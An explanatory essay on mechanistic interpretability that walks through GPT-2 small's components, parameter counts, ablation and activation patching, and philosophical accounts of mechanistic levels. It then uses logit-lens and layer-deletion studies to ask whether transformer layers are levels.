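# Describing the inside of neural networks in levels: components, layers, circuits and modules

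## What parts does a neural network have by design?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers design the arrangement of the calculation, but a training procedure sets the numbers, adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers can therefore draw an exact diagram of a network and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the calculation inside trained networks to explain what they do.

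Researchers describe neural networks at very different scales. Some work with whole layers and some with single neurons. Others look for a "circuit" of a few dozen parts scattered over many layers, or for an algorithm that the whole network carries out. It is an open question whether these descriptions form levels like organism, organ, cell and molecule in biology, where each level explains the one above it. Nobody disputes the parts that the designers put in, though.

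### From text to prediction

The transformer is the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. GPT-2 small, the smallest of four language models that OpenAI described in 2019, is a convenient example. It is weak by current standards, but its weights are public and many interpretability studies use it.

GPT-2 predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. A space counts as part of the token that follows it, so "Hello" at the start of a text and "Hello" after a space are different tokens with different ID numbers, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation shows. For each token, the network looks up a vector (a list) of 768 numbers in a table called the embedding and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the text. The network then keeps one running vector per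 token, and every later step changes it only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

Twelve layers follow. Each one contains an attention block and then a block of neurons known as an MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron", an old name for a plain neural network). Write hᵢ for the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ for the output of that layer's attention block and mᵢ for the output of its MLP. The update rule, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a survey of the field, is then:

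aᵢ = Attnᵢ(hᵢ₋₁)

mᵢ = MLPᵢ(hᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

The MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it, so the order of the two blocks matters. Applying the rule twelve times gives the final state as one long sum:

h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

This sum is the reason why so much interpretability work starts from transformers. Each block's contribution is a separate term, and one can ask what any term adds to the final answer. It also means that layer 9 has direct access to whatever layer 2 added, unless some layer in between has cancelled it. But the terms are not independent of one another, because every block computes its contribution from the sum of the earlier ones. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector that GPT-2 applies at the input of each block. For a fixed input, most of it folds into the neighbouring weights.)

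Each attention block has twelve attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. Each of these vectors is 64 numbers long. The head compares the query with every key to get a set of weights that add up to one, then uses the weights to average the value vectors, which carry information from the tokens. An output matrix turns the average into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the current token's stream.

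An MLP, by contrast, handles each token separately. It has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream, then applies a fixed function that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into roughly zero. The neuron multiplies its own vector by the result, and the MLP adds all these scaled vectors to the stream.

After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with every token in the vocabulary and produces a score for each, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

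According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. Attention has to do the routing because no other component connects one token to another. But researchers had to study trained models to find that MLPs retrieve facts, because the architecture alone doesn't show it.

### Counting the parts of GPT-2 small

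The designed parts are nested, so larger ones contain smaller ones. In GPT-2 small, one head has four weight matrices of 768 × 64 numbers, or 196,608 weights in total, plus 192 additive constants called biases. One neuron has 768 incoming weights, a bias and 768 outgoing weights.

| Part | Number in the network | Parameters in each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 124,439,808 |
| Layer | 12 | 7,087,872 |
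| Attention block | 12 | 2,362,368 |
| Attention head | 144 | 196,800 |
| MLP | 12 | 4,722,432 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 1,537 |
| Token embedding | 1 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embedding | 1 | 786,432 |

The totals are slightly larger than the sums of the listed parts because they include small items such as the layer normalisations and the biases that all heads of a block share. The grand total matches the online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. Other sources give different figures for the same model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the paper that introduced GPT-2, gave 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers, lists 80 million, which is close to the 85 million parameters in the twelve layers alone.

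Nearly a third of the parameters, the difference between 85 and 124 million, are outside every layer, and most of these are in the token embedding. GPT-2 uses the embedding table twice, first to turn tokens into vectors and then to turn the final vector into logits. So even the parts the network has by design are not quite neatly nested inside one another.

Heads raise a similar issue. The original description of the transformer stacks the results of all heads in a block and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. They prefer the second description because it shows each head as a separate contributor, though the first runs faster.

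There is even less reason to count the 768 individual numbers in the residual stream as parts. If we rotated the space they span, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. Rotating the space of MLP neurons in the same way would change the network's behavior, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Halfway through GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons have added to a vector of 768 numbers, or 24 neurons per dimension. This is one reason to expect superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions.

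### Parameters, activations and working parts

A network's parameters stay the same whatever the text, while its activations, the numbers it computes from a particular text, differ from one prompt to the next. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and for a prompt of two tokens it computes 73,728 neuron activations, two for each neuron. The word "head" can therefore refer to a fixed set of 196,800 parameters or to the activations computed with them for a particular prompt. Most experiments on heads change the activations and leave the parameters as they are.

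Layers, heads, neurons and weight matrices are architectural components, which designers build in before training begins. Researchers identify a functional part by what it does in the trained network. It may coincide with one architectural component, take up a fraction of one or spread over many. Philosophers who write about neural networks tend to list the two kinds together. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats deep networks as nested mechanisms and counts neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns among the relevant components. Yet Rabiza also notes that circuits emerge during training and are not modules laid down in advance. Researchers can therefore read the number of layers from the code, but they need experiments to establish that a circuit exists.

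Researchers often refer to three kinds of functional part. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this noun is plural", usually as a direction in its activation space. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that accounts for one behaviour. A module is a group of functional parts that serves a family of tasks and is largely independent of other groups. Programmers also use "module" in a different sense, to mean any block of network code.

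### Removing a part and swapping its activation

Researchers find out what a part does by interfering with it and watching the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of paired prompts suited to this. In one pair, "The parents" should continue with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The logit difference is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", so it is positive when the model gives "are" the higher logit. In an invented example, the difference might be +4 for "The parents" and −2 for "The parent".

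Ablation removes one part's contribution. The researcher runs the model on "The parents" again and overwrites a chosen head's output before it enters the residual stream. All later steps then use the altered sum. If the logit difference drops from 4 to 1, the head was helping to produce the plural verb. If it stays at 4, removing the head made no difference on this prompt with the rest of the network in place.

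The result depends on what the researcher substitutes for the original output. Zero is the simplest choice, but Arora and colleagues caution that it may push the network into states unlike any it normally reaches. In their main tests, they replace v(x), the part's activation on the prompt x, with the average of v over a whole dataset. If that dataset has equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, the average keeps what the head contributes to every sentence and removes what it contributed because this subject was plural. A researcher can also insert the head's activation on another input.

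Activation patching makes that last option into a more pointed test, because the other input differs from the first in just one respect. The researcher runs "The parents" and stores the activations, then runs "The parent" and replaces one head's output at the noun with the stored one. Nothing needs replacing at "The". Tokens in GPT-2 draw only on themselves and on earlier tokens, so the two runs are identical up to the noun. If the logit difference now rises from −2 to +1, this one replacement has covered 3 of the 6 units that separate the prompts:

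share restored = (patched − unpatched) / (target − unpatched) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

So the head's output carried information about number, and the later layers used it. Patching finds only the parts that account for the difference between two inputs, so the choice of the second input determines what the experiment tests. A head that does the same thing on both inputs will score zero, even if the model could not form a sentence without it.

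In practice, researchers attach a small piece of code, called a hook, where an activation appears. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* provides a hook for every notable activation. The same procedure works for a single neuron, a head, a whole layer or any collection of these, so researchers can use it without assuming that one size of part is the right one.

### Where the hope of a readable hierarchy came from

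The idea that trained networks can be divided into understandable parts gained acceptance in work on images. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what the filters in an image classifier respond to. They found that filters in the early layers respond to edges and those in deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns.

The most influential statement of the idea came six years later from a group at OpenAI, in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* proposed that interpretability researchers study the small parts of a network closely, down to individual weights, instead of looking for a simple account of the whole, as biologists did when microscopes revealed cells. It made three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features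 into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The paper modelled this list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and it acknowledged that Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, had turned out to be badly wrong.

Their evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One family of its neurons detects curves, each in a different orientation. The group tested these neurons with photographs, synthetic images and rotated examples. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand according to their theory, and it behaved much like the original. They also traced a dog-head detector back through several layers, where separate pathways for heads facing left and right inhibit each other before later neurons combine them.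 A car detector used window detectors for the top of its field of view and wheel detectors for the bottom. The group said they had only anecdotal evidence that features recur across models.

Olah and colleagues admitted that claims about circuits are much smaller in scope than claims about a model's behaviour. They suggested that, with enough effort, researchers could break the large claims down into small ones. In this hierarchy, circuits would be a foundation for understanding the whole model.

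The same essay reported problems with the plan. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. When Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers in 2021, they studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. In GPT-2 small, MLPs hold two thirds of the parameters in every layer.

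The comparison with cells also requires choosing which part of a network corresponds to a cell. A cell has a membrane, so its boundary is visible under a microscope. The nearest equivalent in a network is the neuron, which the designers marked off. But the first claim of *Zoom In* compares the cell to the feature, a direction that may run across many neurons, and nothing in the architecture marks where one feature ends and another begins. There are therefore two candidate hierarchies for the same 124 million numbers. In one, weights make up heads and neurons, these make up layers, and layers make up the network. In the other, features make up circuits, and circuits perhaps make up modules. The first certainly exists, because engineers built it, but it may not be the one by which the trained network works.

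## What makes one thing a lower-level part of another?

Biologists often explain a system by describing its parts. A physiologist explains how the heart pumps by describing its chambers and valves, then explains how a chamber contracts by describing its muscle cells. Philosophers who take such explanations as their model call their approach the new mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the earliest clear statement of this approach was the 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. In it, Bechtel and Richardson set aside the older question of how one theory reduces to another and looked at how scientists discover mechanisms.

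*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. For GPT-2, the starting condition could be the prompt "The parents" and the finishing condition the logits for "are" and "is".

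### Parts that contribute to a phenomenon

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, built an account of levels on this idea in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) and refined it later. Craver, in *Levels* (2015), writes S for a whole and ψ for what it does, and X for a part and φ for what the part does. The central claim is then:

Within a mechanism, one thing's activity is at a lower level than another's if and only if it takes place inside the other's activity, in space and time, and contributes to it.

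His main example is an animal learning its way through a maze. As one component of this learning, the hippocampus, a brain region, forms a map of the maze. It does this partly by strengthening connections between its cells, which neuroscientists call long-term potentiation. That strengthening depends on the opening of NMDA receptors, proteins in the cell membrane. The example has four levels, and each lower level explains how something on the level above works.

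Craver calls a part "relevant" if it contributes to what the whole does, and many parts do not. Suppose Eric plays on a championship pool team. His hair is part of him, and he is part of the team, but his hair contributes nothing to the team's victory. The contraction of his arm muscles does contribute, because it helps produce the shot, which helps produce the victory. For this reason Craver always starts from a topmost activity, the phenomenon, and counts a part as a component only if it contributes to that activity. Anyone could divide Craver's dog Spike into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections, but nobody could explain the dog that way. We could likewise cut the list of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters into a hundred equal stretches. Each would be part of the network, but probably none would have a function of its own.

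Levels defined this way apply only within one mechanism. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, note that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses, because neither is a component of the other and they do not belong to one mechanism. By contrast, Oppenheim and Putnam proposed in 1958 that the whole world has six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. Craver considers even "cells are at a lower level than organs" too loose. The cells of the hippocampus contribute nothing to the kidney, and a single cell may be a component in some activities of the hippocampus and not in others. Researchers have to find out case by case how many levels a mechanism has.

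For neural networks, this means that we can test the claim that "neurons are a lower level than circuits" only after naming the neurons, the circuit and the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain.

### Do we need the word "level" at all?

On this account, "lower than" has a clear meaning but "at the same level as" hardly has one. Povich and Craver say only that two components of the same mechanism are at the same level if neither is part of the other. This has an odd result if a second brain region, the entorhinal cortex, also contributes to learning the maze. A synapse in the hippocampus is not part of the entorhinal cortex, so the two are at the same level. The hippocampus is also at the same level as the entorhinal cortex, yet the synapse is at a lower level than the hippocampus.

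Eronen, in *Levels of Organization* (2015), concluded that the mechanistic account of levels has fundamental problems and that philosophers should replace levels with better-defined notions, chiefly composition (what is part of what) and scale (how large or fast things are). If these two notions explain everything that levels were meant to explain, talk of levels adds only the false suggestion that things line up in layers.

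Povich and Craver accept that being at the same level has no deep significance. They say their account keeps only the part of the ordinary scientific concept of levels that matters for explanation. Craver adds that people can't give up the metaphor of levels because it is too basic to how they organise the world.

The reply concedes most of Eronen's objection. Both sides accept that parts compose wholes, and both reject layers that run through all of nature, so much of the remaining dispute is about a word. But Craver also requires that a part contribute to a given phenomenon, which neither scale nor composition settles. For interpretability, the objection implies that it is a mistake to ask which level an attention head is "on". We can only ask what it is a working part of and what its own working parts are.

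### The watchmakers and near decomposability

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon used a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why we should expect parts within parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever someone interrupts him. Hora first builds small stable assemblies and then combines them, so when he is interrupted he loses only the assembly he is working on.

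Simon gave each watch 1,000 parts and set the chance of an interruption at 1 in 100 for each part added. Tempus must add all 1,000 parts without interruption, so he finishes a watch with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000 attempts. Hora works in assemblies of ten and finishes each assembly with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Simon concluded that complex systems which survive disturbances will tend to consist of stable parts, which in turn consist of stable parts.

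Povich and Craver think the watchmaker parable is about stability. Systems with largely independent parts can lose, repair or change one part without upsetting the others. They therefore think it misses the point to object that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece. The parable gives weaker grounds for expecting such parts in a neural network, because training usually adjusts all the parameters together, a little at a time, and no step resembles the watchmaker Hora putting a finished assembly aside. Training might still favour independent parts for some other reason, but we would need evidence from trained networks to know.

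Simon called this property near decomposability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains it in terms of groups of parts that interact more, or more intensely, with one another than with anything outside the group. In a small invented example, four tanks of water, A to D, exchange heat through metal rods. Thick rods join A to B and C to D, and thin rods join all the other pairs. The table gives the fraction of the temperature difference between two tanks that each rod transmits in a minute.

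| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.40 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | – |

The new temperature of tank A after one minute is therefore:

A + 0.40 (B − A) + 0.01 (C − A) + 0.01 (D − A)

Suppose A starts at 30 degrees and the other three at 10. After one minute, A is at 21.6 and B is at 18.0, while C and D have only reached 10.2. After three minutes, A and B are both close to 19.4, and C and D are at 10.6. The two pairs then slowly approach each other, reaching 15.4 and 14.6 after an hour.

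Someone who ignored the thin rods would predict that A and B settle at 20 degrees and that C and D stay at 10. This prediction is off by only 0.6 degrees after three minutes, but 4.6 degrees after an hour. So one can study each pair on its own over short periods, but has to include the thin rods over longer ones.

We can also approximate the slow process by treating A and B as a single tank and ignoring how the heat is divided between them. If B had started at 30 degrees and A at 10, C and D would have warmed up exactly as before, because their warming depends only on the average temperature of A and B. This makes the pair a unit at a level between the single tank and the whole system.

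The links between a part and everything outside its group must be weak in total, not just individually. If a part has one link of 0.40 inside its group and forty links of 0.01 to parts outside it, the outside parts together can influence it as much as the inside one. This could easily happen in a transformer, because each block reads a sum that all earlier blocks have added to. Link strengths in a transformer also vary with the prompt, because the attention weights do, so a group that looks isolated on one kind of text may not be isolated on another.

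If every rod instead has the same strength, 0.14, each tank exchanges as much heat as before, but pairing A with B is no better than pairing A with C. The four tanks are still interacting parts of the system, with no level between them and the whole. Povich and Craver make the same point about regular networks of simple nodes, which they say have no nearly decomposable structure between the behaviour of the whole and the activities of the parts. They mean idealised networks and make no claim about trained language models. But a language model also consists of very many simple units of a few kinds, so we cannot assume that it has intermediate levels.

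### Sums, sizes, stages and descriptions

Scientists also use the word "level" for relations that have little to do with working parts, and several of these relations appear in writing about neural networks.

The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, so rearranging the grains doesn't change it. Philosophers call such a whole an aggregate. A mechanism, by contrast, depends on how its parts are arranged. In Craver's example, reshaping the cells of an animal's hippocampus into a bust of the Dalai Lama would leave their mass the same, but the animal would lose its map of a maze. The arrangement can be simple. Povich and Craver point out that two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone.

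Removing parts can often show whether their contributions simply add up or depend on each other. Suppose two parts have the values 2 and 3. If the output is their sum, setting the first to zero lowers it by 2, setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, and setting both to zero lowers it by 5. If the output is their product, setting either or both to zero lowers it by 6. The separate effects then add up to 12, twice the combined effect, because each part affects the output only when the other is present. A real system can mix the two. GPT-2's residual stream, for example, is a sum of terms that depend on one another.

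Size gives yet another ordering. A part is never larger than its whole, so mechanistic levels also run from large to small, but most small things are not parts of a given larger thing. Craver mentions the five-millimetre louse that attaches to a thirteen-metre grey whale. The louse interacts with the whale but is not part of it. Similarly, in GPT-2 small a neuron is far smaller than an attention head, but no neuron is part of a head.

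Neuroscientists also use "low-level" and "high-level" to describe visual areas, but they are referring to stages of processing. V1 is among the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and area MT comes later. Activity in V1 affects activity in MT, but V1 is not part of MT.

Stages are easy to confuse with parts because one word can stand for a process or for its result. Povich and Craver discuss the example of long-term potentiation. The opening of the NMDA receptor is a part of long-term potentiation if the term means the whole process, from the first stimulation to the strengthened synapse, but it is one of the causes if the term means only the strengthened synapse.

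The neuroscientist David Marr used "level" in yet another sense in *Vision* (1982). He distinguished the computation a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. These are levels of description, meaning different ways to describe one whole. Craver's example is a device that subtracts 1 from 3 and returns 2. If 3 and 1 are the base-2 logarithms of 8 and 2, then the result is the logarithm of 4, and the device has divided 8 by 2. The same algorithm carries out subtraction in one setting and division in another. It would be odd to call the algorithm a part of the division, or its cause.

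When a mousetrap's trigger goes down, the catch slides and the bar completes its arc. Once all this has happened, the trap has fired. The sliding of the catch is at a lower mechanistic level than the firing because it is one working part of the firing. The complete sequence is the firing itself described in more detail, so it is not at a lower level. In the same way, all of a network's weights and activations together are not a level below the network.

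### How experiments show that a part is relevant

Craver's account depends on a way to tell which parts contribute to a phenomenon. In 2007 he proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part is a component if we can change the phenomenon by changing what the part does, and can change what the part does by changing the phenomenon. For example, damage to the hippocampus makes an animal worse at learning mazes, and putting the animal in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus.

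Each half of the condition excludes cases that the other allows. Blood flow in the brain increases while people work on a mental task, but this alone does not make blood flow part of the explanation. A person whose heart stops will fail any task, but we would not expect the heart to respond differently to different spelling questions. Similarly, if an attention head adds the same vector on every prompt, removing it may ruin the output, but its activity does not depend on whether the noun is singular or plural.

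Craver regards the condition as sufficient but not necessary. The walls around an engine's pistons are an exception, because they do not change while the engine runs. Redundant parts are another, because removing one of them can have no effect. Povich and Craver also list alternatives to the condition. Couch counts a part as relevant if it belongs to a set of factors that together suffice for the phenomenon but would not suffice without that part. Other philosophers look for parts that lie causally between the mechanism's start and its finish.

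The best-known criticism comes from Baumgartner and Gebharter, who argued in 2016 that mutual manipulability is incoherent, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports. They started from a standard theory of causal experiments by James Woodward. Under this theory, an experimenter testing whether one thing influences another must change the first without affecting the second by some other route. But a phenomenon consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change it without directly changing at least some of its parts. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". No experiment can therefore isolate the influence of the whole on its parts, which makes half of the condition impossible to meet. Craver himself had written in *Levels* that one cannot intervene on the properties of a whole without intervening on what underlies them.

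Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in 2021 in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*. They stopped defining relevance by mutual manipulability but kept mutual manipulability as a guide to evidence for relevance. They argued that a part is relevant because it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. In a so-called top-down experiment, the experimenter starts the mechanism by supplying its input and records what the part does, without intervening on the mechanism as a whole. A matching bottom-up experiment changes the same activity of the part and records the mechanism's output. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and neither is fat-handed in the way the critics described.

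The reply works well for neural networks, where the input and output are clear. Activation patching already combines the two experiments. Changing the prompt shows how a head responds, and patching shows how that response affects the logits. But if causal betweenness requires only some path from the input through the part to the output, almost every component in a transformer qualifies. The experiments have to show that the part passes on the particular difference we want to explain.

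### Philosophers on neural networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should study it as biologists study an organism. Like Rabiza, they are interested more in functional parts, which emerge in training, than in the architecture. They think researchers should break a behaviour down into sub-functions, find the parts that perform them and, where possible, rebuild the system from what they have learned. In the best case, this produces an explanation on several levels, which Kästner and Crook illustrate with a diagram of nested circles based on Craver's.

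Their main case is the curve circuit in InceptionV1, which has about 50,000 parameters and spans five layers. They give particular weight to the replacement that Olah's group built by hand. They consider this a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

That is good evidence that Olah's group had understood the circuit, but it supports only a modest hierarchy, with one clear step from a whole to its parts inside one circuit. Edge filters feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. Line detection is a working part of curve detection, and one level down, if "curve detection" means the entire process starting from the pixels. If it means only the firing of the curve neurons at the end, line detection is an earlier stage rather than a part of it. The case does not show that the rest of InceptionV1 divides into circuits in the same way.

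Networks can also be too large for anyone to inspect one parameter at a time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Kästner and Crook argue that such inspection is unnecessary, because many patterns recur within a network, which reduces its effective complexity, and because an explanation can be useful without going down to single parameters. They also think networks are easier to study than brains, because researchers know all the connection weights and can carry out any intervention they can think of. The argument about recurring patterns holds only as far as patterns do recur. Olah's group showed such recurrence for families of neurons in the early layers of an image classifier.

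Rabiza considers whether neural networks are mechanisms. Strict mechanists require an explanation to specify every causally relevant part, including the physical ones. But a neural network is an abstract specification, and computers usually run it as operations on large matrices, without a physical object for each neuron. Rabiza replies that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which leave out physical detail on purpose and are still good enough for most of the questions people have about AI systems. If we accept this, we also have to adjust the idea of a part. Craver's components are physically inside their wholes, but we can't learn a neuron's role from where its numbers are stored in a computer's memory. In a network, one thing is part of another when its calculation is included in the other's.

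Rabiza also discusses an objection from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argued in 2020 that a map of subcomponents would not make a deep network transparent, because its functional units are tiny, simple and numerous. Rabiza answers that researchers have since found better units than the neuron, such as circuits and patterns of activation. This meets the objection only if those units interact weakly enough for us to understand them separately. Otherwise we would have fewer parts to study, but their connections would be just as hard to follow.

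Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take a more relaxed view of levels in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They describe mechanisms nested within mechanisms. For example, the firing of a neuron in the brain is a simple activity at one level, and the opening and closing of ion channels explains it at the next. In their view, no level is more real than the others, and none is uniquely mechanistic. Which level matters most depends largely on the researchers' goals, so they see no reason to expect a single correct decomposition of a network. They also defend the study of behaviour, which some interpretability researchers treat as a rival approach, because a search for mechanisms has to begin with a well-described phenomenon.

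Under Craver's definition, different phenomena can have different components, so what counts as a component depends partly on which phenomenon researchers choose to study. But once they have chosen a phenomenon and a measure of interaction, whether the network's parts fall into groups is a fact about the network. Kästner and Crook, Rabiza, and Williams and colleagues argue from conceptual considerations and selected cases, and one cannot tell from such cases how strongly the parts of a whole network interact.

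### Four tests for a level

The philosophical account gives four tests that one can apply to a network.

1. Parthood. The calculation of the whole must include the calculation of the part. A neuron in GPT-2's third layer belongs to that layer's MLP. It does not belong to the fourth layer, even though the fourth layer uses its output.

2. Relevance to the phenomenon. The part's activity must change when the relevant feature of the input changes, and imposing the same change on the part must alter the output.

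3. Organisation beyond a mere sum. Researchers can remove two parts separately and then together, and compare the effects. They have to fix the measure in advance, because effects that add up exactly in logits will generally not add up in probabilities.

4. Near decomposability. The parts in a group must interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything outside the group, counting all the outside links together.

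Parthood and relevance are enough to put a part at a lower level than the whole. The parts must also be organised for the whole to be a mechanism rather than a heap. Near decomposability determines whether there are any levels between the whole and its smallest working parts. Thousands of a network's neurons might meet the conditions of parthood, relevance and organisation, while no way of grouping them meets the condition of near decomposability. The network would then be a mechanism with only two levels, the neurons and the whole network.

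## Are a network's layers levels?

Engineers count a transformer's layers from the input upwards, so they call layer 9 "higher" than layer 2. The numbers give only the order of processing. Layer 2 runs before layer 9 but is not part of it.

People still treat layers as levels because a network's representations often seem to become more abstract with depth. In image classifiers, early filters respond to edges and later ones to dog heads or cars. Researchers looked for a similar order in language models by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from a layer's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, this probing work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers who probed BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, found a rough order from grammar in the earlier layers to meaning in the later ones.

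*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a view of language models that fits such findings, in which early layers handle syntax, middle layers capture meaning and deep layers carry out complex reasoning, each building on the results of the one before. The paper calls this "compositional assembly". On this view the layers are still stages, but they would at least be ordered by increasing abstraction.

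Results from probes are less tidy. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell, so word meaning is not easiest to find at the top of the network. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

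### Reading a prediction halfway through

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist published a more direct way to follow a computation through the layers in 2020. The method, called the logit lens, converts the residual stream into a prediction before the network has finished. GPT-2 small computes its final prediction from the stream after layer 12:

p = softmax(W · Norm(h₁₂))

Here Norm is the final layer normalisation, W is the embedding table in its second role of producing logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To apply the logit lens after layer 6, we put h₆ in place of h₁₂:

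p₆ = softmax(W · Norm(h₆))

Let Fᵢ be everything that layer i adds to the stream, so that h₁₂ = h₆ + F₇ + … + F₁₂. The logit lens leaves out the last six terms. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that this amounts to assuming these terms add up to zero.

The logit lens can therefore miss information that a layer holds in a form the final step cannot decode. A later variant, the tuned lens, corrects for this with a small trained translation for each layer. Curth and colleagues preferred the original because they wanted to know how close the stream already was to a readable answer, whereas a trained translation predicts what the stream will become after further processing.

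Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how uncertain a model's next-token prediction is at each layer. Their measure, entropy, is zero when one token has all the probability and about 15.6 bits when GPT-2 spreads the probability evenly over its whole vocabulary. Entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers and began to fall steadily around the midpoint. So halfway through, the models already represented the meaning of words, but their predictions were still spread over many tokens.

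Curth and colleagues gave models short family stories. One says that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, then begins a sentence whose next word should be "daughter". In every model they tested, the logit lens gave family words very high probability at a layer about two thirds of the way through. In almost all of them, that probability fell again in the last layers. One model, Phi-4-Reasoning, reached up to 50 per cent accuracy on the longest stories at intermediate layers but only 10 per cent at the end, where its top choice was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model's later training had prepared it for a different prompt format, but whatever the cause, the last layers did more than refine an answer.

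### Removing, swapping and repeating layers

If each layer depended on a finished product from the one before, removing a layer should ruin everything after it. Because a transformer layer only adds to the stream, researchers can test this by leaving out what one layer adds. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any one of the others barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

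Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at naming the most likely next token. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some of the Pythia models, though not in GPT-2. Middle layers mattered much less, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

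However, a single deletion is a small change to a deep network. If each deletion preserved 95 per cent of the accuracy independently of the others, twelve deletions would leave only 0.95¹², or 54 per cent. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) therefore altered whole blocks of middle layers at once, mainly in Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They tested Llama2-7B on science questions, common sense, word prediction and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and scored the results on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (the intact model). The table lists their changes from least to most harmful.

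| Change to the middle layers | How it works |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All receive the same input; their averaged output goes through them again, three passes in all |
| Random order | They run one after another in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | They run from last to first |
| Parallel | All receive the same input, and the next layer receives the average of their outputs |
| Skip | They do not run |
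| Repeat | Copies of the centre layer replace them |

The models did better with layers shuffled than with them removed, so the layers still contributed something useful when their input came from a different layer than usual. But the layers are not interchangeable. Repeating the centre layer was by far the worst change, and performance soon fell to chance. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated additions push the stream away from the states the remaining layers normally receive.

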